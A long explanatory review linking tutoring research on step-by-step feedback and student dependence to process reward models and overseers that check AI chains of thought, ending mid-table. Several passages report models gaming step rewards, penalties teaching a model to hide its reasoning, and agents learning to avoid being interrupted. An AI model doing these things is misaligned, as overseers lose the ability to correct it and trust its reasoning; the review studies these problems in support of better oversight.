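Tutoring in smaller steps gives the tutor more decisions to make, and it may make them badly. In *When Is Tutorial Dialogue More Effective Than Step-Based Tutoring?*, Chi, Jordan and VanLehn (2014) compared Andes with Cordillera, a physics tutor that worked in substeps. At each substep, Cordillera could either ask the student for the next piece of reasoning or supply it. One version chose at random, another followed rules developed with guidance from human experts, and a third used a policy learned from records of earlier students.

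Only the version with the learned policy beat Andes, by about one standard deviation on the final test. The other two did no better than Andes, although their students trained for more than twice as long. The plateau may therefore partly reflect how poorly tutors use their access to a student's reasoning. But the comparison is imperfect because the groups took part in different years, Cordillera included discussion of concepts that Andes lacked, and Cordillera's students trained for 260 minutes on average, compared with 116 for Andes. When Chi and colleagues adjusted for time, the advantage remained on five of six measures.

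Some evidence also suggests that granularity should depend on the student. *Investigating Learning in an Intelligent Tutoring System through Randomized Controlled Experiments* (Razzaq, 2009) tested mathematics software with 366 eighth-grade students. Students in regular classes seemed to gain more from working through each problem step by step, while honors students seemed to gain more from seeing complete solutions at the end. The complete solutions also came later, so the experiment could not separate the effect of granularity from that of timing.

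A follow-up gave students the same amount of time with each method and showed solutions immediately. Weaker students gained 19 percentage points with step-by-step help and about 8 with solutions, while stronger students gained 11 and 15. None of these differences was statistically significant by the usual standard. Weaker students spent an average of only 12 seconds reading a solution, and stronger students spent 31, so step-by-step help may have worked partly by holding weaker students' attention. That benefit would probably not carry over to a model.

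Zhou, Yang and Chi (2019), in *Big, Little, or Both?*, found nearly the reverse. Their software chose at random, either for each whole problem or for each step, whether to show students the solution or have them work it out. Among 302 students, there was no overall difference between the two levels. When the researchers later split the students by ability, the stronger ones had done better when the software chose for each step, and the weaker ones when it chose for whole problems. The study varied how finely the software mixed examples with practice, not how finely it checked work, but it is still a reason not to assume that weaker learners always need smaller pieces.

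### How a process reward model works

A process reward model does for a chain of thought roughly what a step-based tutor does for a student's work. To train one, developers collect solutions, divide them into steps and label each step. The model reads the question and the solution so far, then predicts the label. In the version that Uesato and colleagues built, the score after step k estimates:

P(steps 1 to k are all correct | question, steps 1 to k).

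An outcome-trained reward model can also give a score after each step. The difference is that during training, every step in a solution gets the same label, depending on whether the final answer was right. Its score therefore estimates:

P(the final answer will be correct | question, steps 1 to k).

These scores could differ sharply after a wrong step such as "42 ÷ 7 = 7". An ideal process reward model would score the step near zero, but an ideal outcome-trained model would score it high if the reasoning model usually corrects such mistakes. An overseer needs the outcome-trained model's score to avoid false alarms and the process reward model's score to locate the error.

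A model trained only on whether final answers are correct can still learn to judge individual steps, much like a model trained on step labels. Uesato and colleagues found that their outcome-trained model's scores agreed more closely with the labels for individual steps than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. This is probably because checking the arithmetic is the easiest way to predict whether an answer to a grade-school problem is right. They caution that the result may be specific to this set of problems.

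Labelling only up to the first error, as Uesato and colleagues did, saves work and spares labellers from judging later steps that follow logically from a false one. It also makes process and outcome supervision easier to compare, because both kinds of label carry the same information about a fully correct solution, and process labels add only the location of the first mistake in a wrong one.

Developers use the resulting scores to pick the best of several finished solutions, to steer a search while the model is still writing, or to reward the model during training. They can therefore decide how finely a reward model scores independently of how often a system acts on the scores.

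### Two early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues trained their process reward model on 1,560 solutions to 530 grade-school problems, with nearly 10,000 labelled steps. They used this model and an outcome-trained one to select from 96 solutions to each test problem. Final answers were wrong 14.1% of the time with the process-trained model and 14.8% with the outcome-trained one. Among correct answers, 3.5% and 4.4% respectively had faulty reasoning. So step labels made little difference once a reward model was used to select solutions.

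They also tried selecting the best continuation after every step instead of waiting for complete solutions, which raised the rate of wrong answers by 1 to 2%. This was an early sign that frequent checks can reduce accuracy even when the checker is trained to judge steps.

Lightman and colleagues made the comparison on a much larger scale in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition-style mathematics problems, then tested their reward models on 500 held-out problems. The process reward model selected a correct solution from 1,860 candidates per problem 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome-trained model and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

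The two large reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so comparing them did not isolate the effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which both kinds of model learned from the same solutions, and process supervision again did better. Lightman and colleagues used much harder problems than Uesato and colleagues and about 80 times as many step labels, which may explain why they found a clear advantage.

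Researchers have since found ways to avoid most of the human labelling. One is to have a model finish the solution many times from the same prefix and count how often it gets the right answer. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) points out that these scores are also harder for a model to exploit during training than those of a trained reward model. But the completion counts measure the chance of success from a given point, not whether the last step was correct.

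### Rewarding progress

A step can be correct and still useless. If the model repeats that there are 42 usable pencils, it has made no mistake but is no closer to the answer. Setlur and colleagues, in *Rewarding Progress* (2024), proposed scoring a step by how much it changes the chance of success:

progress(k) = V(steps 1 to k) − V(steps 1 to k − 1).

Here V is the probability that a chosen model, called the prover, will reach the right answer from that point. Suppose the prover succeeds 90% of the time after step 2 of the pencil problem. Step 3 scores −0.6 if the wrong division cuts that to 30%, and 0.05 if the correct division raises it to 95%. A step that just repeats the number 42 scores about zero.

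A very strong prover could recover from almost any mistake, and a very weak one would fail whatever the step, so the quality of a step would barely change either one's chance of success. Setlur and colleagues found that the prover should differ from the model writing the solution, and that a weaker prover can still help a stronger model. Compared with outcome reward models, their method made search more than 8% more accurate and 1.5 to 5 times more efficient, and it needed about a fifth to a sixth as many samples in training.

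*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses a related idea to shorten chains of thought. A step gets a positive reward only if it raises the model's confidence above its highest earlier level, so repetition is not rewarded. An overseer could use such a measure to notice a model going in circles, which a check for false statements would miss. Progress is also harder to judge from a single line, since many useful lines only prepare for a later one.

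### What counts as a step?

Tutoring software usually gives students boxes to fill in or equations to enter, so its designers have already decided what a step is. A chain of thought has no predefined steps, so researchers divide the text in several ways, each of which can put a boundary in the wrong place.

The simplest method is to split the reasoning at blank lines, which reasoning models naturally write between thoughts. *TRACES* (2026) describes sentences as too small a unit for hard problems, where one mathematical step often takes several. But blank lines depend on the model's formatting, which can change during training. *InfoDensity* (2026) therefore uses fixed chunks of 50 tokens in training. *Stepwise Penalization* also uses a fixed number of tokens but extends each chunk to the next line break so that it doesn't end mid-sentence.

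Another option is to look for words such as "Wait" or "But", which often signal a change of direction. *RREDCoT* (2026) criticises this as treating the text too much like human thought. A model can also change course without using them.

A more elaborate method cuts where the model is most uncertain about its next token. The usual measure is entropy:

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is low when one token is nearly certain and high when several are plausible. *PRPO* (2026) cuts the text at the highest peaks, with a minimum distance between them, and has a process reward model score each segment. The hope is that these peaks mark real decisions, such as whether to divide or subtract.

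Some entropy peaks only reflect a choice of words. If a model is equally likely to write "so" or "therefore", its entropy is high, but the reasoning will probably continue in the same way. *RREDCoT* tries to reduce this problem by cutting at line breaks and similar markers, then repeatedly joining the neighbouring segments with the lowest combined entropy. Entropy-based methods also need the model's token probabilities, which an outside overseer may not have. *TRACES* notes that these methods often separate equations that belong together.

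Developers can instead ask the model to mark its own steps, but this adds tokens and the model may mark the steps incorrectly. According to *PDCR* (2026), some systems need extra training to produce the markers. A method called Behavior Cue Reasoning uses changes in the model's working answer as checkpoints, so each check is tied to something that could affect the result.

Overseers are hard to compare because they check reasoning in pieces of different sizes. Int-Bench's teachers saw 50 characters at a time, which is often less than a sentence, while SOMA checks every 256 tokens, which may contain several steps of mathematics.

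### Checking less often on the same budget

Process and outcome supervision are two ends of a scale. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* points out that an outcome reward model is formally a process reward model that treats the whole solution as one step. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested the points between these two ends.

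The paper first illustrates the trade-off with a monkey typing at random while a perfect checker looks on. With 26 letters and a check after each one, the monkey needs an average of 26 attempts per letter, or 52 for two letters. If the checker waits until both letters are typed, the average rises to 676. Frequent checks therefore save an error-prone writer a lot of work. A writer who usually gets the next ten letters right gains much less from them, and every check still takes computation.

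In the experiments, one model wrote several partial solutions, with steps separated by blank lines, and a process reward model scored them. The system kept the best ones and let each continue for g − 1 steps without a check. It then generated several alternatives for the next step and scored the solutions again. With g = 1, the system checked every step, and with g equal to the number of steps in the solution, it checked only finished solutions.

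Longer intervals between checks also reduce how much the system writes. If it tries four alternatives at each check, it writes four steps for every one it keeps when g = 1, but six steps for every three it keeps when g = 3, which is half as many per step kept. It can use the compute this saves to explore more solutions.

Chen and colleagues compared different intervals between checks, using similar amounts of total computation. The strongest of their three writing models did best with a check every three steps. On 500 competition-style problems, it reached about 88% accuracy this way, using roughly a quarter of the computation it needed to reach 87.5% with a check at every step. The second-strongest model did best with a check every two steps and got worse when checks were four steps apart. The weakest model, which had no special training in mathematics, did best with a check at every step.

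Difficulty had a less consistent effect. In the main set, harder problems needed more frequent checks. But on problems from the AIME, a much harder high-school competition, all three models tended to do better with fewer checks when they had enough computation. Chen and colleagues suggest that these problems may benefit from broader exploration, or that the reward model may be less reliable on them. If the reward model is less reliable on them, hard problems need more frequent checks only when the checker can judge them reliably.

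In the same paper, a bigger reward model that checked every two steps beat a smaller one that checked every step when the budget was large, but did worse when the budget was small.

Finally, they used a separate set of 250 problems to choose the best interval for each difficulty level. The table gives the strongest writing model's accuracy on the main set.

| Solutions generated per problem | Check finished solutions only | Check every step | Check at the chosen interval |
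|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 87.6% | 87.0% | 90.1% |
| 128 | 87.4% | 89.3% | 90.1% |
| 256 | 87.2% | 88.8% | 90.4% |

The chosen interval also used 51% to 59% as much computation as checking every step. Most of the savings came from writing fewer alternatives rather than from less frequent scoring. The method relied on knowing each problem's difficulty in advance, which an overseer would normally have to estimate.

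These results only partly resemble the tutoring plateau, where working in units smaller than a step usually made little difference to learning. Here, checking too often made the strongest model less accurate. The checks and extra alternatives used up computation, and the reward model may have been judging unfinished thoughts. With 64 solutions, checking every step was slightly worse than checking only at the end.

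The units also differ. Chen and colleagues found that more than half of the score changes across two steps were smaller than 1% of the scoring range, so a "step", meaning the text between two blank lines, may be closer to a tutor's substep than to a full step. If so, checking every two or three of these steps is about as fine as step-based tutoring, and the two sets of results are closer than they first appear.

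Both lines of research suggest that a solver needs closer checking when it would struggle to do the task alone. But the evidence from models comes from small systems and mathematics problems, and it measures accuracy on the current problem rather than lasting learning. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes the best mix of granularities as an open question.

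### Why some developers dropped step rewards

Process rewards have had less success in training than early results suggested. DeepSeek's report on its R1 model (2025) lists them among its unsuccessful attempts. According to the report, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. A model may also game its step scores, and retraining the reward model to keep up takes more computation and complicates the process.

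*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes a broader set of failures. The researchers split reasoning by sentence, line break and explicit tag, then scored the pieces with judge models, fixed rules and entropy measures. None of these approaches helped, across three model sizes and two problem sets. Any plausible way of scoring steps was specific to one type of task, such as linear algebra, and did not carry over to logical inference.

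Elsewhere, the gains from step rewards have been small. In a test on problems that combine images and text, *PDCR* reports a score of 58.3 with outcome rewards alone, 58.5 with a simple form of step rewards, and 59.1 with its own method, which treats visual perception and reasoning separately.

One reason may be that outcome rewards already carry some information about steps. The training method GRPO generates a group of solutions to the same problem and rewards each one relative to the group's average. Suppose four solutions share the first two steps of the pencil problem, then two divide correctly and two do not. The rewards and penalties on the shared steps cancel out, while the correct divisions are rewarded and the incorrect ones penalized. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* shows that this happens when solutions in a group begin with the same text. So unfair penalties on correct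 early steps can average out over many attempts, even if no one labels the steps.

DeepSeek's reasons for dropping process rewards apply mainly to training. DeepSeek reports that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but that their benefits in large-scale training were small compared with the extra computation. At run time, the reasoning model can't gradually learn to exploit the checker, but a search through thousands of candidate chains can still turn up a wrong one that happens to score highly.

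## Does frequent correction make a learner dependent on it?

Frequent correction doesn't reliably make students dependent. Dependence comes mainly from help that supplies the answer, especially when students can get it without thinking. A reasoning model could also become dependent during training, because if an overseer catches most of its errors, the model earns little extra reward for catching them itself. No one has tested this directly on overseen chains of thought.

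Learners are dependent on help if they do well while they have it and worse once it stops. If their performance only drops to the level of classmates who never had help, the help taught them nothing but did no harm. If it drops below that level, the help kept them from learning something they would have learned alone. An experiment can distinguish these outcomes only if it includes a group that worked without help.

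The LISP Tutor's five-lesson study included a group that received no feedback, and students who were constantly corrected did no worse than that group. Schooler and Anderson's small experiments suggest that constant correction can hurt learning, as the guidance hypothesis predicts.

### The assistance dilemma

Help with a hard step saves time and keeps a student from getting lost, but a student who receives the step has not worked it out. In a 2007 review, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven called the choice between giving and withholding help the assistance dilemma. Students may never reach a solution if they get too little help, and may reach it without learning anything if they get too much.

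Koedinger and Aleven returned to the subject 14 years later in *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors*. Cognitive Tutors, a family of school programs descended from the LISP Tutor, mark each step and offer hints on request. The review repeats an earlier conclusion about the hints, that "help helps, but only so much." The hints seem to have a modest effect on learning, although no study was ideally designed to measure it.

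How much a hint helps also depends on the learner's skill. In records of students' work, hints helped mainly at a medium level of mastery. Students who had barely begun to master a step did no better with a hint than by simply trying the step. The weakest learners may therefore need close checking, as some of the evidence on granularity suggests, but gain little from explanations.

Cognitive Tutors guard against dependence by requiring students to show a skill unaided before moving on. When a student gets through a step only with help, the software later sets another problem that needs the same skill.

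### Getting the answer out of the tutor

Some students guess or click through hints to avoid the work. *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) calls this "gaming the system".

Observers watched 70 students, aged about 12 to 14, during a two-period lesson on scatterplots. They watched one student at a time for 20 seconds, in a fixed order, and made 563 observations. They saw 24% of the students gaming at least once, although gaming took up only 3% of the time.

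Students who gamed more often tended to score lower on the final test. The correlation was −0.38, about as strong as the link between test scores and prior knowledge (0.32). Chatting took up 11% of the time, but its link with scores was weaker and not statistically significant. Lost time alone therefore doesn't explain why students who gamed more had lower scores.

The eight students who gamed most scored 44% on the final test, compared with 78% for the 53 who never gamed. However, the heavy gamers had also scored much lower on a preliminary test, 8% against 49%. Baker and colleagues also compared them with 24 students who had started just as low but never gamed, and who scored 68% on the final test. The remaining gap is large but, with only eight heavy gamers, not statistically significant. Gaming may also be partly a symptom of something else, such as having given up on the subject.

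*In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems yields robust learning*, by Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues, describes an attempt to discourage gaming. An animated character called Scooter looked angry when the software detected gaming, and gave students extra exercises on any step they had gamed through. Observers saw 18% of students gaming with Scooter and 33% without, a difference just short of statistical significance.

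Scooter did not improve learning overall. But the students who received the most extra exercises caught up with the rest of the class, while students who often gamed the system without Scooter fell further behind. Scooter's angry expressions had no visible link with learning. Making students do the work they had skipped may have been the useful part, although the number of exercises was not randomly assigned.

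### Tutors who stopped explaining

Human tutors can withhold a great deal of explanation and feedback without obvious harm. In *Learning from human tutoring* (Chi, Siler and colleagues, 2001), 11 tutors each helped one eighth-grade student with a text about the circulatory system. A week later, the same tutors each worked with a different student, with instructions to avoid explanations and feedback and instead ask open questions such as "What's going on here?"

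| Average per session | Ordinary tutoring | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor's explanations | 327 | 7 |
| Tutor's feedback comments | 94 | 44 |
| Student's statements | 206 | 375 |
| Length | 1.80 hours | 1.81 hours |
| Test scores on four types of question | 64%, 45%, 35%, 31% | 65%, 46%, 33%, 41% |

None of the differences in test scores was significant, but with only 11 students in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The tutors also had more experience by the second session, and they still gave almost half as much feedback as before. The study had no group that simply read the text. An earlier experiment with a nearly identical text did, and prompted students did better than students who read it twice alone.

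Explanations still worked when they contained the answer to a test question. On questions whose answers tutors had stated outright, their students earned 75% of the available points, compared with 44% for the same tutors' prompted students. Prompted students must have made up the difference on questions whose answers no tutor had stated.

Prompting also made test scores depend more on the student's ability. Reading ability strongly predicted scores in the prompted group, with correlations from 0.65 to 0.86, but not in the ordinary group. Similarly, general ability mattered more in the LISP experiments when students had less help. Withholding help is therefore safer for a learner who already has the skills to manage without it.

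### Knowing whether you are right

A learner can also depend on a tutor to judge whether an answer is right. *Factors Affecting Feeling-of-Knowing in a Medical Intelligent Tutoring System* (El Saadawi, Azevedo and Castine, 2010) studied this with 23 people using a pathology tutor.

One of their measures, G, shows how well a person's confidence matches their accuracy. Take every pair made up of one right and one wrong answer. Let C be the number of pairs in which the person was more confident of the right answer, and D the number in which they were more confident of the wrong one. Then:

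G = (C − D) / (C + D).

A score of 1 means that confidence always picked out the right answer, and 0 means that it was no guide at all.

On the first day, immediate feedback improved both learning and G. On the second day, the researchers gradually withdrew the feedback and gave half the participants other aids to self-assessment. Self-assessment declined as the feedback went away. The other aids did not prevent this decline in tests separate from the tutoring program, though measurements taken inside the program were more favorable to them.

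This fits Corbett and Anderson's finding that students with immediate feedback judged their own progress better than students without feedback, but it also suggests that the benefit may not last. The study covered only two days, so withdrawing the feedback more slowly might have worked better.

### Trials with AI tutors

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when students lose access to a chatbot that can give them complete answers. The experiment involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school and ran over four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

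Some students practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which had instructions designed to protect learning. A comparison group had no AI. Grades on practice problems were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than in the comparison group. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than the comparison group.

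This dependence was harmful, because the students did worse than the unaided group. The safeguards in GPT Tutor removed most of the harm. Students did far better in practice with GPT Tutor, but this was a poor predictor of what they could do alone, as practice scores were in the research on movement. Students may not notice the problem. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that those who used AI were too optimistic about their learning.

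*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three shorter experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. Participants worked on fractions or reading comprehension, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, the assistant already had the solution to each problem, so participants could get it by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

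| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Fractions | Fractions | Reading |
| Participants analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Problems solved after using AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Problems solved by the unaided group | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Problems skipped after using AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Problems skipped by the unaided group | 11% | 7% | 1% |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment. The large gap in problems solved in the first experiment is the least trustworthy, because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants could pass that check by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment instead screened people with a test they took without the AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

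The way people used the assistant seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61% of those with the assistant said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the unaided group. The two groups of assistant users had done about equally well on the preliminary test. But people chose how to use the assistant, so the hints may not have caused the difference.

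Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations for why people gave up. Quick answers may make unaided work feel slower and harder, and people who never work alone don't find out what they can do. A simpler explanation for the drop in accuracy is that the aided group had less practice than the unaided group, which had just worked through a dozen similar problems. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the final problems came right after, so the effect could fade within hours.

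In most of these trials, people asked for help and often received complete solutions. An overseer that only marks a wrong step leaves far more of the work to the model.

### Fading the help

Fading means gradually reducing help as the learner improves. A tutor can check less often, for example after every third step instead of every step. It can also reveal less, going from corrections to reminders and then to flags with no explanation. Either way, it needs some estimate of what the learner can do alone, or it may withdraw help too soon.

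Good results while learners have help don't show that they will keep doing well as it is gradually withdrawn. Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues distinguish four possible benefits of support: better study habits while it lasts, better habits after it ends, better learning of the current subject, and faster learning of later ones. Most of their experiments had measured only habits during support and learning of the current subject.

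Students who used the intelligent-novice spreadsheet tutor scored 74% on a test of transfer to new problems a week later, compared with 60% for students whose tutor corrected every error immediately. Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues attribute the higher score to a better understanding of spreadsheet formulas, and doubt that the students' general ability to find errors improved. In a later review, Koedinger and Aleven wrote that they knew of no attempt to repeat the result in another subject.

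Some evidence suggests that a good habit can outlast the support. Walonoski and Heffernan built a display that showed students and teachers when students were gaming. Gaming fell, and it stayed lower in later units without the display. They did not measure whether the students learned more.

### Can a model become dependent in training?

Because only training changes a model's weights, lasting dependence can arise only if the overseer also interrupts during training.

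Suppose a model writes "42 ÷ 7 = 7" in the pencil problem. The overseer corrects it, and the model goes on to answer 9. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training gives credit to everything the model wrote, including the wrong division. Training then slightly encourages an error that it would have discouraged without the correction.

The following calculation is an original illustration, not a published result. Say that a chain contains an error with probability e. The model catches a share q of its errors, and the overseer catches a share m of those that remain. Any error that both miss leads to a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the average reward is:

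R = 1 − e(1 − q)(1 − m).

The incentive to improve self-correction is the rate at which the reward rises with q:

dR/dq = e(1 − m).

With e = 0.3, the numbers are:

| Share the overseer catches (m) | Reward if the model catches 20% | Reward if the model catches 60% | Incentive to improve q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.976 | 0.988 | 0.03 |

An overseer that catches 90% of the errors a model misses also cuts the model's incentive to catch its own errors by 90%. It also hides how poorly the model checks its own work. A model that catches only 20% of its errors is right 97.6% of the time with the overseer and 76% without it.

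The weaker incentive could slow training considerably. GRPO compares solutions within a group, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every solution gets the same reward. If a model with q = 0.2 writes eight independent solutions to a problem, all eight are right 11% of the time without an overseer and 82% of the time with one at m = 0.9. With that overseer, most groups therefore give the model nothing to learn from.

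So far, the incentive shrinks but never becomes negative, so it doesn't push the model to get worse at self-correction. It can become negative if checking is penalized, for example through a penalty on long chains. If the penalty is c per unit of q, the incentive becomes e(1 − m) − c. With c = 0.06, it turns negative once the overseer catches more than 80% of the remaining errors, and training would then favor a model that checks its work less.

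One remedy is to subtract a penalty λ each time the overseer catches an error. The reward and the incentive become:

R = 1 − e(1 − q)(1 − m) − λe(1 − q)m

dR/dq = e[(1 − m) + λm].

With m = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the incentive rises from 0.03 to 0.165. With λ = 1, it returns to 0.3, the value without an overseer, because a caught error is then penalised as much as a wrong answer. If λ is greater than 1, a caught error is penalised more, and the model gains by getting errors past the overseer. Penalties on reasoning can also teach a model to hide its reasoning, and false alarms would penalise sound work.

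The penalty works this way only if the overseer lets the model try first. If the overseer steps in at the first sign of an error and catches a share m of errors before the model can react, the total penalty is λem, which doesn't depend on q. The incentive to improve self-correction then drops back to e(1 − m) whatever the value of λ. The model still has a reason to make fewer errors, but the penalty gives it no extra reason to get better at repairing them. It also gets less practice, because training can't reinforce a repair the model never had the chance to write. These are reasons for the overseer to wait during training, but they don't apply at run time.

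The calculation leaves out anything the model learns from the corrections. If that learning reduces e, the model may end up better off even with a weaker habit of checking.

### When a safety shield comes off

Researchers have studied a similar arrangement in reinforcement learning for agents that act in simulated worlds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a shield, a program that keeps a learning agent from taking unsafe actions. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield replaces the agent's chosen action only if it is unsafe. This second type is closer to an overseer correcting a chain of thought.

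When a shield replaces an agent's unsafe action with a safe one, what the agent learns depends on the reward. If the agent gets the safe action's reward for its unsafe choice, it has no reason to stop making that choice and will keep needing the shield. If it gets a penalty instead, it can learn to avoid the unsafe choice without ever causing the harm.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats reduced learning about danger as an advantage. In one of its test environments, an agent has to avoid an adversary. The shield guards against the adversary's worst possible behaviour, so the agent can concentrate on its task instead of learning to escape by trial and error. That makes sense if the shield is permanent, but if someone later removes it, the agent may face dangers it never learned to avoid.

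Agents can still perform well when a shield is removed gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) describes experiments on agents that could see only part of their situation. Some lost their shield abruptly after 1,000 episodes, or attempts at the task. For others, the researchers smoothly lowered the probability of applying the shield from 1 to 0. This second group performed about as well as agents that kept the shield.

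This result is encouraging for fading, and it points to a benefit that the calculation above leaves out. Rewards were rare in these tasks, and shielded agents learned faster. Early help can lead a learner to successes it would seldom reach alone, which it can then learn from. But good performance doesn't guarantee safety, since only agents with an active shield never broke the safety rules.

### Charging for interventions

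Wagener, Boots and Cheng built a penalty for interventions into a 2021 method called SAILR. It relies on a backup policy that is already reasonably safe. When the agent proposes action a in situation s, the method compares the expected future cost of unsafe events, Q, with the cost of letting the backup act:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, backup).

If this difference, called the advantage, is above a set threshold, the backup takes over. An agent therefore triggers an intervention by choosing an action that is clearly riskier than the backup's, not just by being in danger already. The rule resembles scoring a reasoning step by how much it changes the chance of success.

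Training treats the intervention as the end of the agent's attempt and penalizes the agent, so it learns to avoid actions that would trigger the backup. In simulated tests, the trained policies could operate safely without the intervention mechanism. They also broke far fewer safety constraints during training than policies trained with standard methods.

This supports the idea behind λ, but SAILR rewards an agent for avoiding interventions, which in a chain of thought would mean making fewer errors that the overseer notices. SAILR did not test whether an agent gets better at recognising and repairing an error it has already made.

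### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

Interruptions can also teach an agent to avoid its overseer. Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 paper *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a robot that can either sort boxes indoors or do the more valuable job of fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in. These interruptions reduce the robot's reward for working outside, so it learns to prefer staying indoors, although nobody intended this.

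Whether this happens depends on the learning method. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of an action from the reward r and the value of what comes next. They differ in which next action they use:

Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the next action actually taken).

Here γ is a number that gives later rewards less weight. If a person forces the next action, Sarsa's estimate includes that forced action, while Q-learning's estimate still uses the best action available. Orseau and Armstrong proved that, under certain conditions, Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that interruptions don't bias what it eventually learns. Sarsa needs a simple change to be safely interruptible.

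An agent that avoids its overseer and a model that relies on one have both learned from results that the overseer altered. Both problems can be fixed by having the learner learn as if the interruptions would not happen. Setting λ = 1 in the calculation above has this effect on the incentive to self-correct.

Methods such as GRPO learn from the chains the model wrote, so an overseer's influence on the answer would affect training, as it does with Sarsa. Developers could avoid this by copying the chain just before a correction, letting the copy continue without the overseer, and basing the reward on the copy's answer. The model would then have the full incentive e to catch its own errors, but training would take more computation.

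### Hints that shrink during training

Some developers already give reasoning models help during training and gradually reduce it. They help because a model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. QuestA, a method from 2025, adds about half of a worked solution to hard problems at first, and later about a quarter. UFT, also from 2025, gradually shortens the part of the solution it provides until the model has to solve the whole problem. Models trained with either method did better on problems without hints than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

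Help during training therefore doesn't have to create dependence. But these hints give the model correct reasoning before it starts, whereas an overseer responds to the model's mistakes. A model can learn to continue from correct reasoning without learning to notice when one of its own steps is wrong.

No published experiment appears to have trained one reasoning model with an overseer interrupting its chains and a matching model without one, then compared how well they find their own errors alone. Such an experiment should also include a model whose overseer interrupts less often as training goes on. Final accuracy would not be enough, because a model can improve by making fewer errors or by catching more of them. To separate the two, researchers could insert the same wrong step into each model's reasoning and count how often the model repairs it.

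## Can reasoning models catch their own mistakes, and does outside correction help?

Reasoning models repair most of the wrong steps that researchers insert into their chains of thought, at least on problems they can already solve. They have more trouble with errors they made themselves and didn't correct at the time. In one test, language models missed about nine in ten such errors, even when the same error was presented as someone else's work. Outside correction can help if the overseer knows something the model doesn't, but it can also spoil good reasoning, and models sometimes fail to use accurate corrections.

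### Early attempts at self-correction

In 2023, asking a model to check its own work tended to make the work worse. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
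| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, grade-school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

The common-sense questions were multiple choice, and the wrong options often looked plausible. Huang and colleagues think the request to review pushed GPT-3.5 towards one of them. When they ended the review as soon as the model had the right answer, GPT-3.5 scored 89.7% on the same questions. This method needs an answer key, so it isn't self-correction, but the result shows how much accuracy depends on leaving correct answers alone. Reviewing every answer, right or wrong, is like having an overseer interrupt every chain.

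Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding an error separately from fixing it. They collected 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 model had written for five kinds of puzzle, each labelled with the location of its first mistake, if any. GPT-4, the best of the five models they tested, correctly located the first mistake or reported that there was none only 52.9% of the time. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on the four tasks they labelled. When given the error's location, a model could usually go back and fix it, with little effect on answers that were already right.

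Models also became considerably worse at recognising chains with no mistakes when Tyen and colleagues asked them about each step separately instead of the whole chain at once. Each extra question is another chance to report an error that isn't there, so any overseer that checks every step risks more false alarms.

A 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, concluded that self-correction works when reliable outside feedback is available, and that large-scale training can also enable self-correction. Developers have since trained reasoning models this way.

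### How well models find errors now

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, gave the same puzzles to reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and the smaller open model QwQ-32B. The table shows how often each model located the first mistake. The second GPT-4 column gives the best result from the three ways of asking that Tyen and colleagues tried.

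| Task | GPT-4, whole chain at once | GPT-4, best method | QwQ-32B | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in several steps | 44.0% | 44.0% | 90.3% | 91.0% |
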